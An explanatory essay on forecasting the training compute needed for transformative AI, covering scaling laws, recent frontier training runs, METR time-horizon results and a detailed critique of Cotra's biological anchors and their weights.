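# Forecasting the training compute needed for transformative AI, and whether new ideas are needed too

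## What is being forecast and how much compute training uses now

Compute-based forecasting is a way of estimating when artificial intelligence will transform the economy and society. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI system, and then when some developer will be able to afford it. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Much of the later literature extends, corrects or criticizes it.

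### Training and what it costs

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters, which start out random. A language model is given a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of one). The training program measures the prediction's error, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced it, and applies those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

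Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In the usual kind of network, making a prediction takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, and correcting the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

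FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate, and confusing it with total FLOP often causes errors. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a reference, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters compare totals in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so twelve OOMs are a factor of a trillion. This hypothetical run would use three OOMs more compute than training GPT-3 did. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is off by about half an OOM, which counts as accurate in this field.

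Prediction error falls at a regular rate as training compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss, the standard measure of prediction error, was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as long as the developer divided the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more training. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Later fits add a floor to the loss, because part of any text is arbitrary and no model can predict it.

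These scaling laws are the main reason to think that AI progress can be forecast from compute, but they concern prediction error, and no one has a reliable way to convert prediction error into the ability to, say, run a research project. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, partly fills this gap by observing that performance on a task usually keeps improving predictably once it starts to improve with scale. This can't be used to forecast performance on tasks where models have not started to improve, because there is no trend to extrapolate.

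### Transformative AI

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This defines TAI by its effects, but a forecast of training compute has to be about a model. Cotra therefore asked about a "transformative model", which Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report describes as a single trained model that, if many copies were run, would affect the world's trajectory at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI could arrive in other ways, for instance through several specialised models working together. Cotra chose the single large model because it resembles how developers already work and because it is a brute-force route. If someone finds a cleverer route, TAI will come sooner, so her forecast is something like a soft upper bound on the date.

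Other authors forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the choice of target can move the answer by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Compute-based forecasts are less sensitive to wording. In Epoch AI's reading, Cotra would probably have used the same brain-based estimates under a somewhat different definition of TAI. However, the compute figures don't test the assumption that a system as capable as a brain would be as consequential as the Industrial Revolution.

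### The requirement, and why it needs a date

These forecasts centre on the compute requirement, which is the least training compute that would produce a transformative model with the algorithms of a given year. Cotra stated hers for 2020. It is the number of FLOP that researchers would have needed that year if they had been given a far larger computer than any that existed, but had only the network designs and training methods of the time.

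The answer depends on which year's methods are assumed, because the same result takes less compute as methods improve. One study that Cotra relied on found that, some years after 2012, training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012. Suppose a transformative model would have needed 10^33 FLOP with the methods of 2020, and methods have since become a hundred times more efficient. The model would now need 10^31 FLOP. Two forecasters who quote those figures agree, but a reader who doesn't know which year each has in mind will think they differ by a factor of a hundred.

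Let R be the requirement with 2020 algorithms, C(t) the largest training run that a developer can afford in year t, and E(t) the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2020 and that year. Training a transformative model becomes affordable when

C(t) × E(t) ≥ R.

The product on the left is effective compute. C(t) depends on the price of computation and on how much developers will spend, so a full forecast combines the requirement R with trends in algorithms, prices and spending. Since forecasters don't know R exactly, they use a probability distribution for it and calculate, for each year, the probability that effective compute will have passed R by then.

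R excludes much of what it takes to build and run a model. Training needs data, and newer methods also need environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model acts and receives a score. The calculation assumes that developers can obtain both. R also excludes the compute used for experiments. Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean only the final run, and according to a newsletter headline on its *Our latest work*, final runs account for a minority of companies' research compute. Finally, R excludes the compute used to run a model after training. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, over a model's lifetime, this will roughly equal the compute used to train it. Compute for running models matters here because the definition of a transformative model assumes enough hardware to run many copies, and because reasoning models get better answers by computing for longer before they reply.

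Epoch AI's summary of the case for basing forecasts on compute, rather than on data or ideas, says that researchers proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades before those methods became competitive, and that what changed in the meantime was the hardware. It also compares the rise in training compute since 2010, about ten-billion-fold, with that 44-fold gain in efficiency. The comparison is uneven because the first figure tracks the largest models of any kind, while the second comes from image recognition alone. A more practical argument is that compute has a standard unit, unlike data quality or algorithmic insight. Epoch AI's later report adds that the most useful algorithmic ideas have been the ones that let developers use more compute, so progress in the two goes together. It still lists whether compute is the bottleneck as a key uncertainty. If it is not, capabilities could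 improve faster than the method predicts.

### From running speed to training cost

Forecasters were comparing computers with brains long before large language models existed. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation the retina performs and scaled that up to about 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 2 × 10^16, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and projected that a $1,000 computer would match it around 2020. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also reasoned from the growth of computing power, and for years held to a date in the middle or late 2020s. All three compared the speed of a machine with the speed of a working brain, which gives the year in which hardware could run a mind if somebody already had the program. Developers find the program through training, which can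 take vastly more computation than running it for a second or a day. In 2020, Cotra estimated how much computation training would take by combining the brain's speed with several rival guesses (from childhood learning, evolution and others) about how much experience the training would require.

### The largest training runs so far

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may exist, because developers of leading models seldom publish their training compute. Epoch AI therefore estimates it, either from a model's size and the amount of training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Its table *Compute-intensive models* uses the second method for Grok-3, starting from a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident"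 if it is likely to be within a factor of 3, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30. It had no direct evidence of the size or hardware of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so it guessed from the probable scale of a smaller sibling model.

| Model | Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × N × D, as above |
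| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | *Compute-intensive models* |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, "Speculative" |
| Grok-3 | xAI, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | *Compute-intensive models* |
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |

The record has probably been broken since. The Epoch AI list that names Grok 4 also names an Amazon site used by Anthropic as the largest AI data centre, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) has replaced that site with one twice as powerful, so the Grok 4 entry may be out of date too. There may be no public estimate of even "Speculative" quality for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that its data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. Informal guesses based on each company's supply of chips put the largest models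 of early 2026 between 5 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, but no developer has confirmed any of them. It is safest to say that the largest runs now use 5 × 10^26 FLOP or more, and quite possibly more than 10^27.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimate for any single model, because errors in individual estimates partly cancel. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling about every five months.

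The trend is an average over companies, and GPT-5 went against it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that each new GPT generation had been roughly two orders of magnitude larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. OpenAI trained it, in 2025, with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that the company had found better returns in post-training (the further training that follows the initial pass over text), did not yet know how to scale that up, and chose not to wait because of market pressure. Meanwhile, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Final training runs can therefore shrink while a company's overall effort grows, so forecasters who look only at final runs will sometimes mistake this for a slowdown.

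*AI in 2030* projects that, if the trend continues, training runs will be a thousand times larger by the end of the decade than in 2025. Starting from Grok 4, that would be about 5 × 10^29 FLOP. There are reasons to expect growth to slow at some point. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and have been increasing their use faster than the world builds chips. They can keep doing this only until they hold most of the supply. After that, fourfold annual growth would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double each year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

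The forecast depends on how fast physical compute grows. In a made-up case, the requirement is 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and algorithms improve by half an OOM a year. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 then counts as about 10^29.2 FLOP of effective compute, 3.8 OOMs short. If physical compute keeps growing by 0.7 OOMs a year, effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year and closes the gap in a little over three years. A requirement ten times higher would add only ten months. If spending on chips stops rising, physical compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, which Epoch AI puts at 0.17 OOMs a year. The same gap then takes between five and six years to close, and each further factor of ten in the requirement adds about a year and a half. These additions matter because Cotra's estimates of R span more than ten OOMs.

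### Two questions

Forecasters have tried to estimate R from brains and evolution, from scaling laws, and from the work that existing models can already do.

The other question is whether R is within reach at all. The serious claim against this is that no affordable amount of compute would be enough with current ideas. Hardly anyone would claim that no amount could suffice, since with unlimited compute a blind search through possible programs would eventually find a transformative one. Incremental algorithmic progress, which steadily reduces the compute needed for the same result, is already in the formula as E(t). But a smooth trend in E(t) doesn't account for conceptual breakthroughs, which are new ideas that make feasible what no affordable amount of compute could do before.

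Gains from scaling are hard to tell apart from gains from new ideas, even in hindsight. OpenAI's first reasoning models, in 2024, brought sudden gains on several tests after developers used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make longer computation useful. Epoch AI notes that this looks like scaling, because many researchers had predicted the step, it worked once models were large enough, and the results keep improving with more training compute. It also notes that the step was an algorithmic advance in an area where models had been weak, and that such advances are hard to predict. Epoch AI leaves open how much more scaling AGI needs and whether it also needs significant new algorithms. Cotra had assigned a 10 per cent probability to all her estimates being far too low.

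## Estimating the requirement from brains, lifetimes and genomes

The human brain is the only known system with the range of abilities that a transformative model would need, so forecasters often start there when estimating R. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses six biological starting points, called anchors. Three combine the speed of the brain with what researchers know about training neural networks. Another counts the computation that a brain performs while a child grows up, and another uses the size of the human genome. Cotra's medians for these five range from about 10^27 to about 10^38 FLOP. The sixth anchor counts the computation of every animal brain since neurons evolved. When she released the work in a note titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

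### How much a brain computes

Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, supplied the figure for the brain in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He asked how fast a computer would have to be, given the right program, to perform the brain's tasks at the brain's speed. He estimated 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough.

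The central estimate comes from counting synapses, the junctions across which neurons signal to one another. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 of them, and each transmits a signal about once a second. If imitating one signal takes between one and ten FLOP, the total is around 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra explains this argument in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), an interview about her report. Neurons may also do complicated things internally, but the brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so a neuron's internal processes would have to require about a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much. People who reject the figure mostly think that the brain must do more computation somewhere else. Carlsmith talked to experts and considered many places where this might happen, and found most of those possibilities implausible.

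Cotra centred her estimate for the brain on 10^15 FLOP/s but estimated that a transformative model would need about 10^16. A model could be somewhat less capable than a person and still transform the economy, which might reduce the requirement by a factor of ten. But engineers usually do worse than evolution. A camera has fewer megapixels than an eye and takes more energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but they cost far more to manufacture. She guessed that the network designs of 2020 were a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, so the net adjustment was a tenfold increase.

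These biological figures may not tell us anything about artificial systems. A brain shows that a certain amount of computation is enough for a mind, given the right program. Cotra also has to assume that a trained network would need a similar amount. The synapse count doesn't support that assumption, so the evidence for it has to come from the comparisons with cameras and solar panels. She also acknowledged to Filan that the argument barely depends on when it is made. Someone could have counted synapses in 1960 and reached the same estimate for the algorithms of 1960, although she reckons that algorithms have since improved by one to three orders of magnitude. Her remedy was to make the distribution for the model's size so wide that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would hardly matter. This protects the estimate from a large error, but it also means that the estimate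 only loosely reflects the algorithms of 2020.

Comparisons with smaller animals offer a rough check. Cotra wrote that, by this way of counting, the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers by Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, likewise puts GPT-3 a little below a mouse brain in size. It is hard to see what result would have failed this check, because GPT-3's abilities, such as writing a passable essay, are so different from a mouse's, such as finding food and avoiding predators.

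Cotra's better defence is that the alternatives are worse. Many people forecast AI by drawing a line from what it could do 20 years ago through what it can do now, but she told Filan that nobody agrees what to put on the vertical axis. Some people had told her that AI had automated 0.1 per cent of jobs and that transformative AI was a thousand years away. Others thought that AI had mastered vision, hearing and language and only needed someone to combine them. A count of FLOP at least gives them a common scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI sooner than Cotra does, rejects the method altogether.

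The 10^16 figure is best read as a plausible size for a model that would be big enough. It is much weaker evidence about the smallest model that would be enough, which matters because R is by definition a minimum.

### The training formula

For the three neural-network anchors, Cotra estimated the cost of training as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

- F is the computation that the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For a language model this is about three or four words.
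- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. It is roughly how much experience the model needs before it learns whether it did well on one training example.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α convert the number of parameters into a number of training examples. Cotra estimated them from learning theory and from the record of existing models, and used values of about 1,700 and 0.8. With α at 0.8, a model with twice the parameters needs about 74 per cent more examples.

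Cotra based F, which is 10^16, on the brain, and derived P from F by looking at how existing networks are built. Common designs use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each output. A model working at human speed might produce between 0.1 and 10 outputs per second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4, and react to events in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra expected developers to limit the number of parameters, because more parameters need more data. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which makes P about 3 × 10^14, slightly less than her figure for the brain's synapses.

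Raising the parameter count of 3 × 10^14 to the power 0.8 gives 3.8 × 10^11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives about 6.5 × 10^14 training examples, or about two per parameter. Each example requires 10^16 FLOP for every subjective second it lasts. If examples last 32 seconds, each requires about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, and the whole training run requires about 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

Cotra split the possible values of H into three ranges of equal width on a logarithmic scale and treated each range as a separate anchor.

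| Horizon | Range of H | Middle value | Product of central values (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

Her medians are up to twenty times lower than the products because she combined the quantities' full probability distributions, not just their central values. For both the medians and the products, changing H alone raises the requirement by six or seven orders of magnitude across the table.

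The 2022 DeepMind paper *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* raised the estimate of α to about 1. It found that a developer who wants the best result from a given amount of compute should increase training data in direct proportion to parameters. Jacob Hilton, commenting on a post in which nostalgebraist (2022) shared the paper, calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than the models of the day would need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated, because 100,000 to the power 0.2 is 10. Her central transformative model is about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, so by the same reasoning its compute requirement rises by a factor of four or five, which is small compared with the effect of the horizon.

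Epoch AI's *Direct approach* criticises the model for having so many free variables and so wide a range of answers. Cotra agrees that the range is wide, and told Filan that her distribution for the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude across all the anchors. That width is a fault only if someone knows enough to justify a narrower range. The free variables are a more serious problem, because a forecaster can adjust H to reach a date they already have in mind, and in 2020 no measurement constrained H.

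### Why the horizon was the largest uncertainty

A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback immediately, so its horizon is about a second. A program that plays StarCraft, a strategy video game, may play for ten minutes before the game is won or lost. A student may work on a hard problem for an hour before checking the answer at the back of the book. In the extreme case, natural selection depends on whether an animal reproduces, which takes years. Each of these is one example in the formula, but the longest takes many millions of times more computation than the shortest.

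Long horizons are different from noisy feedback, although researchers often use the word "noise" for both. If an image classifier learns only one time in ten whether it was right, developers can show it ten times as many images, all at once. If a robot has to make a pot of coffee before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, it must perform the steps in order. The only way around this is to reward the robot for intermediate steps, which requires somebody to know which steps are good. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as past ones, but not that their horizons would stay the same, because horizons had already grown from seconds for Atari games in 2015 to minutes for StarCraft and similar games by 2020.

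Cotra worried that very long horizons might be needed because a transformative model would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person does. The economy is full of tasks that appear in no training set, and existing training methods are far less efficient than people at learning. Cotra points out that a professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 subjective years of reading and was still much less useful than a person at nearly every language-based job. Researchers had used the same basic method, stochastic gradient descent, for decades without making it dramatically more efficient in this respect. She therefore thought that developers would need meta-learning, which means using the inefficient method to produce a model with its own, more efficient way of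 learning.

Evolution seems to have done something similar. It selected animals that learned well, based on how they fared over a generation, which for our ancestors lasted months or years. If it takes that long to tell which of two similar learners is better, each example used to train a good learner may have to last that long too. In one version that Cotra describes, many copies of a model would compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years per episode. They would have to run thousands of times faster than real time, so people could supervise only a tiny fraction of what they did.

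She also gives reasons why developers might avoid all this. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A long decision often consists of short steps, and a model that has learned the steps can combine them. Skills may also generalize, so that a large enough model trained on short sums might learn the rules of arithmetic, which work for sums of any length. Finally, the long-range part of a task may be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 became strong with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match takes about twenty, because its excellent short-range tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

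A real training run would mix examples of many lengths, and the average length is very sensitive to the mixture. If 99 per cent of the examples last a second and 1 per cent last a year, the average is more than three and a half days, which puts the whole run in the medium range and raises the compute it needs to about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. Cotra also tried a rule that assigns a fixed share of the examples to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent. Cotra expected the long examples to dominate when she began the project, but was unsure by the end.

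Horizon length was therefore the largest uncertainty in her report, because she considered values from one second to several years plausible and the requirement rises in direct proportion to the value chosen. She could not estimate it by extrapolating from existing models, as she did with the amount of data per parameter, because developers had only trained models with short horizons. In the interview with Filan a year later, she named brain computation as the most important input and horizon length as the second. The two rankings are compatible because brain computation affects every anchor and enters the training formula twice, through F and P. A tenfold error in brain computation changes the result by about 1.8 orders of magnitude, so moving from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other changes it by about seven.

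Karnofsky reports that the technical reviewers found horizon length the most contentious part of the analysis, and he thinks that it errs towards making the requirement too high. He gives the example of an essay, which takes a person hours to write. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce an essay by doing so repeatedly, without needing to be trained on a million whole essays. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* goes further, tentatively concluding that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the requirement, because it is hard to measure and because developers can save compute in ways that the formula omits, such as starting a model on easy tasks and moving to harder ones.

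### Long tasks after short training

Cotra told Filan that her mind would change most if a model needed much less compute than the formula predicted to learn a task that seemed to have a long horizon. She imagined a puzzle game in which good players take up to an hour to solve a level and get no score until they finish. The models of 2025 and 2026 provide evidence of roughly this kind.

The best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at about four minutes for GPT-4 and a little over five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In May it estimated at least 16 hours for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure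 anything above that. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most reasonable changes to the statistical model lower the recent figures, though they usually stay within the very wide margins of error.

METR's time horizon measures how long a task a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon length, H, is the length of the examples used to train it. Her premise implies that a model needs a great many long examples before it can do long tasks. This can be checked with her formula. A model with a trillion parameters, using about two FLOP per parameter per token at about five tokens per second, has an F of 10^13. Training it on hour-long examples would require about 7 × 10^12 of them and roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 500 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. A model a tenth of that size would still need about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight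 times as much as Grok 4.

Yet models now do many tasks that take experts hours. They learn mostly from text, which they predict one token at a time. In later stages of training, they attempt whole problems and receive a score at the end. Developers disclose little about these stages, but some of the attempts are long. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before being scored has worked for about half an hour at human reading speed, which is a medium horizon by Cotra's definition. But no developer had the compute to run trillions of such attempts. A comparatively small number of them, added to an enormous amount of short-range prediction, seems to have been enough for models to learn these tasks.

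This is fairly strong evidence against the premise for tasks that take hours, but it is weaker than it looks for longer ones. METR's tasks are largely software problems that a computer can mark, and these suit the new training methods unusually well. The people whose times METR uses are also experts who already have the relevant skills, whereas Cotra's argument for horizons of a year was about acquiring new skills, and timing an expert for an afternoon can't test that. So the short-horizon anchor has become considerably more plausible relative to the medium one, and the case for the long one rests more than before on the single claim that a model can't learn to learn like a person without practising for subjective months at a stretch. Even the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP is about 20,000 times the estimate for Grok 4, before any allowance for better algorithms since 2020.

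### The computation of a lifetime

The lifetime anchor needs neither a parameter count nor a horizon. A person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to grow from a baby into an adult at the height of their powers. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s throughout, the total is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

This was only about ten times the compute DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar in 2019. Cotra didn't believe 10^24 FLOP would be enough, and moved the median up by about three orders of magnitude, to 10^27. She calls the size of the shift somewhat arbitrary, but gives four reasons for making it larger than the one order of magnitude she had added to the brain's running speed.

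The first is that models that were not close to transformative have already trained on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. GPT-3's training text amounts to about 100 lifetimes of reading, AlphaStar played for about 10,000 lifetimes, and OpenAI's Dota program played for about 200.

Her second reason comes from the training formula. A model that takes ten times more computation to run also tends to have ten times more parameters, which need more data, so training it takes about a hundred times more computation. This argument draws on the neural-network anchors, and anyone who doubts those will give it little weight.

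Next, she compares the brain's running speed to the energy a device uses, and the computation of a lifetime to the energy needed to manufacture the device. A brief investigation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano had found that human inventions are typically one to three orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts in energy use, and three to five orders of magnitude worse in the energy needed to make them. Learning is how a mind gets made, so on this analogy the larger penalty applies to the computation of a lifetime.

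Finally, babies are born with a head start, which may include some grasp of faces, physical objects and the structure of language. Even if researchers could build the same head start into a model, they would need trial and error to find out how. A model without that head start would need extra computation to catch up.

The last point connects the anchor to an old dispute in psychology about how much of the mind is innate. Filan suggested that people who think babies are blank slates should favour the lifetime anchor, and that people who think babies are born with a lot built in should look to evolution instead. Cotra replied that the connection is looser. People might learn nearly all their specific knowledge and habits after birth, but do so using an exceptionally good learning method that evolution gave them. In that case, the computation in a lifetime would be a poor guide to how much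 compute researchers need if they don't have that method.

She saw two ways in which the anchor could turn out right. A model far smaller than the brain might be enough if it could learn from examples lasting a few seconds, or researchers might find a way to train a brain-sized model on far less data than every existing trend implied. She thought both unlikely. At her central estimate of brain computation, the unadjusted figure is 10^24 FLOP, which is no longer tenable. GPT-4's training used about twenty times as much, with better algorithms than those of 2020, and it didn't transform the economy. The adjusted median of 10^27 FLOP is much harder to rule out this way, because Grok 4 used about half that amount.

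### The information in a genome

A human brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses, but the genome that guides its growth contains far less information. It has about three billion base pairs, each of which holds two bits because it can take one of four values, for a total of 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Evolution selected among genomes and did not have to set each synapse separately. The genome anchor assumes that researchers could do something similar, so it keeps the brain-based F of 10^16 but uses 7.5 × 10^8 parameters instead of 3 × 10^14.

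The horizon has to be long because evolution selected genomes by how whole lives turned out. Cotra used a range of 1 to 32 years, with a middle value of about five. Multiplying the central values gives about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and her median from the full distributions is 3 × 10^33. The examples are five times longer than in the long-horizon anchor, but the compute requirement is tens of thousands of times lower, entirely because there are so few parameters to set.

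Taken literally, this would mean building a network in which each parameter governs millions of operations per second, whereas each parameter in an ordinary network governs between one and a hundred operations each time the network runs. Cotra doubted that anyone could do it soon. Such a design would save so much compute that researchers would already have adopted it if it were easy, and their experiments with similar designs had not gone well. There is also little reason to expect gradient descent to work on such a network, since a tiny change to one parameter can alter all the operations it governs.

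She was more sympathetic to a looser reading, in which the size of the genome measures only how much there is to learn over long horizons. Developers would train an ordinary network mostly on short examples, and the number of long examples they needed would be proportional to the size of the genome. This would be one way to decide how to mix short and long examples.

She argued against both readings by considering a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain. Because mice can learn fairly complex new behaviours, she supposed that such a model could learn to master an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, as fast as a person does. It might have an F of 10^11 and 3 × 10^9 parameters, and by the ordinary formula, training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at the prices she assumed. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a model that learns video games quickly.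 But the mouse genome is about the same size as the human one. If the number of long examples depends on the genome, she argued, the developer needs only 7.5 × 10^8 of them, and the cost falls to between $2 million and $3 million. Researchers could easily have afforded that, and several had tried to build models that learn new skills quickly. As of 2020, none had succeeded at anything that takes a person more than a few minutes to learn, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

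A flaw in the cost estimate weakens this argument considerably. Cotra got the low price by assuming one training example per parameter. But the genome anchor uses the same K and α as the neural-network anchors, and with those values 7.5 × 10^8 parameters need about 2 × 10^10 examples, or 28 each. The mouse-sized experiment would then cost about $77 million. An ordinary network would cost $200 million, less than three times as much, because in her example it has only four times as many parameters as the genome has bytes. If it is unsurprising that nobody had spent $200 million on such a project by 2020, it is hardly more surprising that nobody had spent $77 million, so the absence of such a model does little to distinguish the genome anchor from the others.

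## Weighting the estimates and updating on models already trained

The estimates of R from brains, lifetimes and genomes run from about 10^27 to 10^38 FLOP, and the sixth anchor, evolution, adds another at about 10^41. A forecast needs a single distribution, and Cotra made one by giving each anchor a weight. The weight is her probability that the smallest sufficient amount of compute lies roughly where that anchor puts it. The probability that R is at most some amount x is then

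P(R ≤ x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + w₇p₇(x),

where w is an anchor's weight and p(x) is the probability that R ≤ x if that anchor is right. At 10^31 FLOP, for instance, the short-horizon anchor contributes half of its 20 per cent, because 10^31 is its median. The sum has seven terms for six anchors because the last term stands for the possibility that R is higher than any anchor predicts. Cotra couldn't say how much higher, so she drew that part of the curve in an arbitrary place, just to make the chart add up to 100 per cent.

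The weights apply to amounts of compute, regardless of the training method. If 10^27 FLOP were enough with 2020 algorithms, Cotra would count the lifetime anchor as correct even if the model had learned in a way nothing like a child's.

### How Cotra chose the weights

She started with the possibilities that require the most computation. She gave only a 10 per cent chance that R exceeds even the computation of evolution, mainly because machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities with far less computation than evolution used. That left a 90 per cent chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough. She put the chance for the long-horizon anchor's amount, or less, at 80 per cent.

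Her reason was that the long-horizon anchor is already based on cautious assumptions: a model that takes ten times as much computation to run as the brain, an ordinary network design, and training examples that last months or years, with no shortcuts. R could still be higher if, for example, gradient descent always gets stuck on a poor solution and can't find a transformative model even among networks that are large enough, or if one of the quantities in the formula is wrong by several orders of magnitude. Cotra thought both were possible but saw no strong reason to expect either. Gradient descent had produced many useful models, including language models, and their inability to learn new skills quickly might only mean that they were still too small. She could see how someone might put the probability at about one-third, but not much lower.

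| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of them | Higher | 10% | 100% |

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight because models need many more examples than people to learn a comparable skill, and because companies could already afford much of the compute it implied. She gave the short-horizon anchor 20 per cent because developers might find ways around long training examples. Several researchers had also told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. She gave the genome anchor 10 per cent, mostly for its looser reading, in which the genome's size indicates how many long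 examples a model needs.

She thought the medium-horizon anchor was the most likely. A model trained on examples lasting hours or days should be able to do more consequential work than one trained on examples lasting minutes. If learning to learn would naively take examples lasting months, the available shortcuts might well reduce that by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which would put it in the medium range. Reaching the short range would take a reduction by a factor of 100,000 or more.

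She got the last two weights by subtraction. The weights of the four anchors that require the least compute add up to 65 per cent, so the long-horizon anchor gets the 15 per cent needed to reach 80, and the evolution anchor gets the 10 per cent needed to reach 90. Her long-horizon weight therefore doesn't come from a separate judgement about long horizons. Anyone who accepts her 80 per cent but finds medium horizons more likely than she does has to take the difference from one of the other anchors included in that 80 per cent.

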